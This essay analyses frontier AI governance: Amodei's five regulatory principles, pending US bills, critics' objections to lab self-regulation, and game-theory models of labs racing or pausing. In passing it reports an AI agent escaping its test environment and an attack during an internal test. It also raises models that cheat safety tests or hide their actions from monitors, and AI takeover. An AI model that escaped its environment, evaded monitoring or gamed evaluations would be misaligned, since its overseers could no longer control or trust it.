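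Amodei's November essay went further than the June one. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, set out what each of its five principles would require:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and discloses serious incidents. It can share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators only.
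2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed organisations test every frontier model. Government can block internal training and use as well as commercial release, through a defined administrative process.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them, much as banks admit supervisors.
4. **A speed limit.** A company has to wait before it can use a much more capable model to help build the next one. This is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement.
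5. **Pacing.** A company cannot train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security have improved to match.

The extension to internal use is important for preventing loss of control. An agency that could only block releases would have had no power over the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal test. A model that helps design its successor may never be released either.

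Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The gap roughly indicates how much longer a company will accept waiting when its rivals have to wait too. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Parekh reports that Amodei calls such steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

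Amodei now rejects self-regulation as a complete solution, even though his company has gone beyond what the law requires. In a passage that Stanton quotes, he warns that even if Anthropic and most other labs were completely safe, "the defection of one company" would be enough to endanger the public. An agreement to control this kind of risk may therefore fail even if five out of six labs keep it perfectly.

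### Whether enforcement is enough

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has a broader objection to self-regulation. In *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, a 2024 Brookings article, he and Blair Levin argued that safety efforts should begin with an enforceable agreement on standards for every company. Without one, they warned, some companies would skimp on safety to make money and leave the rest of society to bear the harm from unsafe products. They commended self-regulation such as the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 statement whose signatories include Microsoft, IBM and the Vatican, but they wanted enforceable standards.

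Wheeler returned to the subject in September 2026, when the labs were promising to coordinate, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. Wheeler wants to make sure that labs make decisions in the public interest, which is a harder test than whether they keep their promises to one another. If every lab agreed to wait 14 days before using a new model for research, and did so, an enforcement body would find no violation, but the public might still have been safer with a wait of 90 days.

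That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other campaigning organisations in a letter to Senate leaders that drew a firmer conclusion. They wanted government, not AI companies, to set binding safety standards, and independent audits to be mandatory. They wrote that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies allow. They also wanted states to keep the right to go further than federal law.

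These groups would probably not be satisfied with Thomas's proposal, because companies would still write the first draft of every rule. Thomas would answer that officials do not know enough to write good rules alone, and that some industry involvement is hard to avoid. Even the European Union's AI Act, which regulates companies directly, leaves technical standards to private bodies made up mostly of industry participants.

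### The developers' own appeals

Some of the people who build frontier models have asked government to get involved. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition of July 2026 called for international pacing tools. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, slightly fewer than The Decoder reported. No company could build such tools for its rivals in other countries, so the request makes sense only if the signatories thought restraint by single companies would not be enough.

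The companies' leaders made three appeals of their own on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. The appeals differed a good deal, though VandeHei and Allen described them together as a plea for strict limits. Only Amodei's essay set out what a law should contain.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wanted labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that people had to keep control over their own future. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Before passing each threshold, a lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

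They suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as a common measure of capability. Constantin reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Perplexity may help labs compare their models, but it cannot show on its own whether people can still monitor them, since two models that predict text equally well might differ greatly in how readily they hide what they are doing.

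Altman and Brockman argued that cautious labs need shared rules to avoid falling behind. They said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, and that the pause had hurt its competitive position. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. A government could check compliance and penalize violations, and Altman had told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards. The November proposal could also become another voluntary agreement.

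Google DeepMind's contribution was the shortest. Hassabis, by then its chair, endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. VandeHei and Allen quote him as looking forward to "working with governments to get this balance right". This is much vaguer than the body he proposed in July.

People close to the president resisted the appeals. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large labs could afford to comply but start-ups could not.

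### What Congress has done

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed the kind of law Amodei wants. In July, Beier and MacCarthy had argued that only swift legislation could restore Americans' trust in AI (*Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, 2026). In September, ABC News reported that technology executives were calling for regulation, but neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act (*Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026).

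Legislators have at least moved from general statements to detailed proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, limits on the growth of capabilities, and liability for some harms |
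| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's November principles. It would let CAISI, the federal AI standards centre, limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of AI development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The Act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor.

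The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has said that AI will be a top priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expected the Trump administration to veto a bill, and that supporters would then need enough votes to override the veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful, because she thought Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing (Stanton).

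### Whether to wait for a law

This record supports the developers' reply that a voluntary body can start sooner. SB 1047, a California bill, initially proposed a state division to set and enforce standards for AI developers. During the debate over the bill, CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* predicted that Republican opposition and industry lobbying would block anything similar in Congress, and suggested that self-regulation might be politically acceptable instead. The new bills suggest that this prediction was a little too pessimistic, though none of them has passed.

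Even a law that passed quickly might take effect slowly. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures would not apply for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and the president signed it at once, those measures would start in about July 2028. Amodei's September forecast of a highly destructive swarm of agents covered only the next 6 to 12 months. If he is even roughly right, developers will have to rely on voluntary measures and emergency orders during the most dangerous part of the wait.

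Voluntary work can also make a later law better. Anthropic began publishing its own safety policy in 2023, two years before California made large developers publish theirs. Under Thomas's plan, Congress would similarly give legal powers to a forum the labs had already built. A voluntary body that started in early 2027 could try tests for loss of control on several companies' models and find out which tests a model can cheat. Legislators could then require the tests that worked.

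For that to happen, the body would have to publish its methods and failures in enough detail for officials to judge them. A company that supports a law in principle may be less willing to hand over evidence that its own model should not pass.

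## The case that developers should not write the rules

Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI systems to banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei proposed that frontier labs agree on limits, Gomez called the labs' plan a cartel in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* He wrote that AI needs guardrails, and that the dispute is over who writes them.

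Critics like Gomez object to developers writing the rules, so better rules or stricter enforcement would not fully satisfy them. They make three arguments, and answering one may not answer the others. The first is that leading companies may capture the process, choosing rules that are easy for them to meet but burden their competitors. The second is that the companies lack legitimacy, because nobody gave them authority to set limits for everyone else. The third is that a voluntary body could displace legislation by reducing the pressure on Congress to pass it.

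### Capture

Much of the cost of following safety rules is the same for a company of any size. Suppose every developer must keep a testing team, secure its computers to a set standard and pay for a yearly audit, at a cost of $50 million a year. This would be 0.25% of revenue for Halden, the large fictional developer from the pausing example, which has $20 billion in revenue, but 25% for Pell, a start-up with $200 million.

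The gap widens if Halden helped to write the rules, because it probably based them on what it already did. If it was already spending $45 million a year on the same work, the rules add only $5 million to its costs, or 0.025% of revenue, while Pell still has to spend the full 25% of its revenue. Halden might even gain overall if Pell's customers moved to it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have similar advantages. They already employ the lawyers and security teams that a demanding certification process would require, and they have connections in Washington, as The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* pointed out. Start-ups and open-source developers mostly lack such staff and connections.

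A purely voluntary body could not make Pell do anything, but its standards could gradually become hard to avoid, for example if banks bought only certified models or insurers refused to cover uncertified ones. Pell would then have to meet rules it had no part in writing.

Gomez gives two precedents. In 1975 the SEC designated three credit-rating firms whose ratings counted under its capital rules, but it never published criteria for other firms to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. Bond issuers paid for the ratings, and the agencies later gave top ratings to the subprime mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985, European car manufacturers obtained an exemption from competition law after arguing that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced them. The ratings case is a warning about government-licensed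 evaluators as much as about voluntary ones, because the regulator kept competitors out.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that lobby for regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The Trump administration later described the labs' request for an exemption as digging a moat, meaning a barrier against competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

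Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, expects the industry to capture the evaluators too. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that banks admit supervisors only because the government makes them, with the threat of heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators, given that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees they work beside, he argued, they will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn the same, their pay will come from funders with a large stake in Anthropic. Karpf thought the closest parallel was Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

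This is a prediction about incentives, and rules could weaken some of them. An industry body could bar evaluators from joining a lab they had assessed for a period such as two years. It could also collect fees from all members and assign an evaluator to each lab. But the labs would have to adopt these rules, which would limit their own influence.

### Exemptions, open standards and self-interest

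Amodei responded to the charge of regulatory capture in an August 2026 post on X, writing that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a cut-off he put at $500 million. Anthropic has also argued for tougher tests for frontier models than for less capable ones, and its preferred form of pacing would slow only the very best models while others caught up.

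In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also argued that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Such a rule would spare Pell the whole $50 million at first, but as soon as its revenue reached $500 million, the same cost would take 10% of that revenue, forty times Halden's share. Lawmakers could soften this by phasing in the duties.

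Thresholds address the worry about compliance costs well, but they do not stop large companies from choosing easy standards for themselves. Karpf complains that Amodei wants government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. A company can sincerely propose such requirements and still be wrong about whether they are enough.

Publishing the standards would help most against rules that are technically weak or unfair to competitors, because outsiders can demonstrate those faults. A university researcher could show that a test was too easy to pass, and Cohere could object if a requirement made sense only for the way Anthropic trains its models. Until companies settle their measures and make them public, independent auditing will be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled", as Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan.

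Defenders of the labs also say that a safety claim can be true even if the company making it stands to gain. In July, Amodei acknowledged that a ban on open-weight models "would protect U.S. AI companies from competition", but said this had never been his goal (Quartz (2026)). Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions. Gomez has a commercial interest too, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises. The Hugging Face attack is evidence of danger regardless of who profits from pointing it out.

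This reply is correct, but it only defends the claim that the danger is real. A company can describe a real danger and still propose a remedy that happens to suit its business. The reply is therefore an answer to critics who dismiss loss of control as a sales pitch, but not to those who accept the danger and want someone else to choose the remedy.

The argument in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) has a similar problem. Sacks had compared a federal AI regulator to the Department of Motor Vehicles, where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn replied that big restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. This is a reasonable defence of regulation, even regulation that slightly favours large companies,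 but it does not extend to rules written by the industry, because San Francisco's restaurants do not write the hygiene code.

### Legitimacy

Developers know more than other people about how likely their models are to escape control. This gives them a strong claim to measure the risk, but a much weaker one to decide how much of it everyone else should accept.

Suppose six labs agree to train a model only if its chance of causing a serious loss of control is below one in a thousand. They publish the figure, test honestly against it and punish any member that exceeds it. Many people might still think that limit far too high, while a patient waiting for a new drug might think it too strict. None of them can change it, however well the labs keep their agreement.

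Gomez made this objection on behalf of people outside the United States. In a written response to Amodei's essay, he objected to "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" agreeing on standards and on how fast the technology should advance (quoted in Huamani and Chan). He thought this became less acceptable as AI became more consequential.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) makes the argument more systematically. It rates six ways of governing AI as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six tests from political theory. The voluntary commitments of frontier labs did worst, failing four tests. The table compares them with the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) regulation of medical devices that use AI, which did much better.

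| Term | What it asks | Labs' voluntary commitments | FDA regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do the people bound by a decision get reasons they could reasonably accept? | Failing | Adequate |
| Accountability | Can an independent body see what a company did, demand an explanation and impose consequences? | Failing | Strong |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or stop the AI system? | Strained | Strong |
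| Non-domination | Can affected people challenge decisions and get them changed? | Failing | Adequate |
| Subsidiarity | Do decisions happen at the most local level that can handle them? | Strained | Adequate |
| Institutional resilience | Does oversight keep working if one part of it breaks down? | Failing | Strained |

Rost credits the labs with investing more in safety than any law required, but he objects that they define what safety means, test whether they meet their own definition, and then interpret the results. He calls this "self-referential opacity". Making a company disclose what it is hiding can fix ordinary secrecy, but disclosure does much less when only that company has the authority to act on the information. When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, outside observers said that it had weakened several commitments. They could read the new version,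 but because the commitments were voluntary, no regulator or other outside body could make Anthropic justify or reverse the change.

Rost made all the ratings alone, and he warns that another analyst might disagree about borderline cases. He also cannot tell whether the labs' commitments scored badly because their models are so capable or because the commitments were so weakly designed. The critics' argument does not depend on the answer, because they object to the weak design itself. More importantly, he assessed company policies and pledges that predate the White House accord and the planned Standards Authority. A joint body could improve accountability, because Mirel could demand an explanation from Halden and a contract could impose a penalty. It would do little for legitimacy or non-domination as long as only developers belonged to it, because the labs would be checking one another's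 work against a definition of safety they had chosen together.

Publishing the standards therefore only partly answers the legitimacy argument. Outsiders also need some power to change them, like the power the SEC has over FINRA's rules. At the June 2026 G7 summit, company leaders offered to share oversight with governments through a common standards framework. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer if government and civil society help set the standards and the resulting standards are enforceable. This would keep the companies' expertise without letting them decide alone.

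In his August post, Amodei argued that fair and objective procedures can spread power out, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. This defence of institutions also points towards public involvement, because courts are independent of the people who appear before them. A standards body that three labs founded and funded would have to show that it was similarly independent.

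An American law would not fully satisfy Gomez either. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Gomez (2026) wrote in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice* that the sudden loss of access to Anthropic's models had exposed how dangerously countries depend on a handful of big technology companies. But the restriction came from a government, one that Canadians and Europeans cannot vote out. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all wanted a US-led body, although Altman also proposed an international forum, as The Next Web reported. A law passed by Congress would give Americans a say, but people elsewhere would still need an international agreement or their own rules.

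### Displacement

A voluntary body might also make a law less likely. Legislators have limited time, and they can more easily put off a difficult vote when an industry appears to be dealing with the problem. Companies that oppose regulation can ask Congress to wait and see how the new body performs. By the time the body has a record to judge, the public may have moved on to other worries.

The politics of the White House accord fit this pattern fairly well. On the day of the signing, Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. The accord left legislation for later, with the line "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Five days later Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, called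 big tech's self-regulation "a proven failure" and urged Congress to act (ABC News (2026), in *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*).

There is also evidence against displacement. Anthropic signed the accord and was showing lawmakers a draft bill by October. Amodei noted in August that only six months earlier, most of the industry had wanted to block all state regulation with no apparent federal replacement. It is hard to say what Congress would have done if the companies had signed nothing.

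The labs' best reply is that without a voluntary body there may be no rules at all. The strength of this reply depends on how likely a law is with and without the body, and on how much good the body does. Suppose that Congress has a 30% chance of passing a good law within two years, and that a voluntary body reduces this to 20%. The body would still be worth having if, in the 80% of cases where no law passed, it did more than an eighth as much good as the law would have done. If it cut the chance of a law to 5%, it would have to do slightly more than a quarter as much good. An organisation that could inspect and penalise its members might manage that, but one that only held regular meetings to discuss best practices probably would not.

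People who prefer self-regulation will not see the loss of a law as a drawback. For Khan and Karpf, comparing self-regulation with having no rules also leaves out the fact that government already has some power over AI companies. Karpf cites Khan's view that the FTC could enforce existing rules much more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

Even if Congress acts, the voluntary rules may shape what it passes. The accord refers to codifying "these steps", meaning the internal controls, outside audits and board committees that the companies chose. Legislators in a hurry could easily start from that list. Someone else would then have to add any measure the companies left out, such as a limit on how fast they build new models.

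## Whether competing developers gain by keeping an agreement

If Halden, Mirel or Tarn, the fictional developers from the pausing example, broke an industry agreement, it might win the market. But all three would suffer if one of them lost control of a dangerous system, so supporters of an agreement sometimes expect developers to keep it without being forced to. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help work out whether the shared danger or the possible gain matters more.

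### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Suppose Halden and Mirel agree to slow down, and each then decides whether to keep the agreement or race. The table gives Halden's payoff in each case, measured in profit or whatever else the company wants. Mirel's payoffs are the same with the names swapped.

| | Mirel keeps the agreement | Mirel races |
|---|---|---|
| Halden keeps the agreement | 3 | 0 |
| Halden races | 5 | 1 |

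If Mirel keeps the agreement, Halden gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by keeping it too. If Mirel races, Halden gets 1 by racing and 0 by keeping the agreement. Halden therefore does better by racing, whatever Mirel does. The same reasoning applies to Mirel, so both race and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had kept the agreement.

Competing AI labs face a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described their position in July 2026. "Pacing the Frontier", which lab employees signed that month, said that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

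The prospects for cooperation are better in a stag hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag only together, though either could catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag if the other will help, but a hunter who waits for the stag alone catches nothing. The developers would be in this position if racing alone were worth 2 instead of 5. Halden would then want to keep the agreement as long as it expected Mirel to keep it, and would race only if it feared that Mirel was about to.

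An industry body's task depends on which of these games the developers are playing. In a stag hunt, reassuring each member that the others are holding back may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, a member that is certain of its rivals' restraint gains even more by racing, so the body needs some way to punish members that race. Political scientists have had the same argument about arms races. Dasdan (2026) notes in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that Robert Jervis analysed the arms race in 1978 as both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

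Loss of control looks more like a prisoner's dilemma if the first company to build a very capable system would take most of the market and probably keep control of the system. It looks more like a stag hunt if a company that raced ahead alone would probably lose control of its system.

### Retaliation and decisive leads

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, companies may cooperate if they expect to face the same choice again. Developers train one model after another, so Halden can keep the agreement but threaten to race forever if Mirel breaks it. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

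Whether the threat works depends on how much Mirel values the future. Let *d* be the value of the next round compared with the present one. It is below 1 because companies prefer to have money sooner, and because there may not be a next round. If Mirel keeps the agreement, it gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, or 3/(1 − *d*). If Mirel breaks it, it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

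3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

So the threat works if Mirel values the next round at least half as much as the present one. A company that valued the next round at 90% of the present one would gain 2 points by breaking the agreement and lose the equivalent of 18 later. The calculation assumes that Halden notices the breach after one round. If Halden took two rounds, *d* would have to be at least 0.71.

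This result also assumes that Halden will still be able to retaliate. Suppose that a developer that breaks the agreement has a chance *q* of getting so far ahead that its rival can never catch up, and then earning 5 in every round. The condition becomes *d*(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.5. If *q* is 25%, Mirel has to value the next round at least two-thirds as much as the present one. If *q* is 50% or more, the threat of retaliation won't deter Mirel, however patient it is.

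Recursive self-improvement is the most likely source of such a lead, because it might turn a few months' advantage into a permanent one. The threat of retaliation may therefore be weakest against the kind of progress Amodei most wants to slow. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, however, that people may overestimate the rewards of racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If that is right, *q* is smaller than many executives suppose. But an executive who wrongly expects a decisive lead will still be tempted to break the agreement.

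### A catastrophe that both would suffer

The danger of racing can make restraint the better choice even if the game is played only once. Suppose there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe that leaves both developers with nothing, and that *p* is the same whether one or both race. If Mirel keeps the agreement, Halden can expect 5(1 − *p*) from racing and 3 from keeping it. Restraint is then better when *p* is above 40%, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

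If Mirel races, though, Halden gets nothing by holding back and 1 − *p* by racing, so it should race however great the danger is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues more generally that a catastrophe shared by all players affects each one's payoff identically, so it cancels out of the decision and its size does not restrain the race. In this example, that is true only if Halden expects Mirel to race anyway. If Mirel would otherwise hold back, Halden's own decision creates the danger, so the danger does not cancel out.

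Restraint can even be Halden's best choice whatever Mirel does, if two more assumptions hold. The catastrophe must be worse for Halden than going out of business, perhaps because its executives expect to die in it, and the danger must be greater if both developers race than if only one does. Suppose the catastrophe counts as −10 for Halden, and the chance of it happening is 20% if one developer races and 30% if both do.

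- If Mirel keeps the agreement, Halden can expect 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 from racing, which is less than the 3 it gets by keeping it.
- If Mirel races, Halden can expect −2 from holding back and 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 from racing.

Under these assumptions, the agreement would enforce itself. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar result for two countries deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. When the harm from losing control is large enough compared with the benefit of winning safely, each country does best to pause. When the harm is smaller, pausing may depend on the countries trusting each other, or both may race. The temptation to race is greatest when the two countries are almost level.

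They also describe a case in which the leader pauses and the country behind races to overtake it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), whose title states its main finding, provides some experimental support for this worry. In its game, two players who always chose safe development could expect 59 points each, while two who always chose unsafe development could expect 68, reduced by their accumulated risk of disaster. Safety was therefore better for both once that risk passed about 13%, but the unsafe choice still earned more points in every round.

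### When developers disagree about the danger

All these results depend on what each company believes about the danger. In the simpler example, where a company holds back only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above 40%, suppose Halden puts it at 50% and Mirel at 20%. Mirel expects 5 × 0.8 = 4 from racing alone, which is more than the 3 it would get if both held back, so it races. Halden knows this, and expects 0 from holding back and 0.5 from racing. It therefore races too, even though it thinks racing has a 50% chance of destroying both companies.

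Agreement about the danger may not be enough either. If both companies put the danger at 50% but Halden is unsure what Mirel believes, Halden should hold back only if it thinks Mirel is at least 50% likely to hold back too.

Real estimates differ even more widely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of a 75% chance of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed. Another group of forecasters, Samotsvety, put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. These figures do not all describe the same event, but if three companies each used a different one as *p* in the example, only the company that believed 75% would want to keep the agreement.

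### When developers can change speed

A real developer can slow down or speed up at any time, and safety research continues while it decides. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in this position. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk does not fall as that lead grows. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

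What happens depends on how dangerous racing is:

- **Low danger.** Both firms race. If they start level with safety research, they cannot sustain a permanent slowdown, because either would gain by breaking it.
- **Intermediate danger.** Racing and pacing are both stable, much as in a stag hunt.
- **High danger.** Pacing is stable, but a race in which neither firm ever slows down is not. The leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

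In one example with intermediate danger, the leading firm gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it slows down alone, compared with 0.3448 if it races. This loss of just 1.5% is enough to keep both firms racing, even though both would be better off if they both slowed down.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, partly because firms then give up less growth by keeping to the speed of that research. A firm already far ahead of safety research may keep racing because it would have to wait too long for safety to catch up. This suggests that developers should agree on a pace early, before any of them gets far ahead of what researchers know how to control. Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress.

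The only harm in the model is the firms' own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

### How much of the race comes from competition

Gan's paper, published in November 2026, tries to measure why competing labs move faster than they would under a common rule. It covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the paper, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for making models more capable. They use another 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

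A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each lab has a business worth a fixed amount, and one lab also wins a commercial prize worth three times that amount. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win the prize. If it finishes a year before both rivals, its chance is 55%, compared with one in three if all three finish together.

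Two forces make the labs go faster than they would under a common rule. They are competing for the prize, and there is an externality, since a lab that slows down bears the full loss from its delay while two-thirds of the reduction in danger benefits its rivals. Gan removes each force separately and both together.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
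|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest remains, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Externality remains, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that maximises the labs' joint value | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is a starting assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and then set the strength of competition so that they would choose that share. Gan uses the model to examine what could lead real labs to race this fast, not to predict that they will.

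The risk is 75% when labs race and 6% under the common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If each lab already counts all the danger it adds, the risk is 33% before the contest is removed and 6% after, which closes only 39% of the gap. The average of these two shares is 65%.

The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores most of the danger it creates responds much more strongly to a prize. Gan's abstract gives the figure of over 90% first, but there is no particular reason to prefer the order that produces it. The result also depends on how dangerous it is to develop at full speed. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when removed first and 20% when removed second, an average of 44%. If the chance is below about 12%, the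 labs would spend more than half their computing power on capability research even without a contest.

Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. Racing labs accept the delay only if it lowers the hazard by 8.3 points, about 33 times as much. Of those 8.3 points, 0.25 come from ordinary impatience for profits, 0.5 from the externality and 7.5 from the contest.

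The common rule in the table is almost a halt. It is optimal partly because the model leaves out what labs earn from customers during the period and what the public would gain from better AI. A rule that could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months would lower the risk only to 47%, but that is still a large improvement and probably closer to what companies might accept.

Restraint by one lab reduces the risk much less than a common rule that binds all three. If one lab slows to the pace of the rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which achieves about 27% of the reduction that the rule would. More competitors also make agreement more valuable and restraint harder. The risk is 53% with two racing labs and 81% with four.

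Gan applies the model to the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed, and concludes that the accord would not slow the race. More safety work would help, but the labs would use some of the extra safety to go faster. If every lab devoted 25% of its computing power to safety, racing labs would raise their research share to 75%, and the risk would be 54%. If the labs devoted the same share to safety but also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

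Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. This conclusion is limited by the model, in which each lab chooses one speed for the whole period, so its rivals cannot retaliate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can retaliate, and the threat of a future race is sometimes enough to keep both firms at a slower pace.

### Promises under commercial pressure

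Anthropic's 2023 safety policy was the first of its kind. Anthropic described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would otherwise pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company dropped this commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic wrote that no developer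 had yet faced having to pause while others went ahead, but that the situation was likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic withdrew the promise because of what it expected its rivals to do, which is how cooperation fails in a stag hunt.

The new policy also contained two promises to delay that depend on competitors. Both promises apply to models that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams.

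- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.

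This is close to a written strategy for a stag hunt, since Anthropic promises to hold back if the others do. But the second promise no longer binds Anthropic if even one competitor is careless or too secretive for Anthropic to judge. An agreement is most needed when several labs are close together and at least one of them is not being careful, and that situation falls between the two cases.

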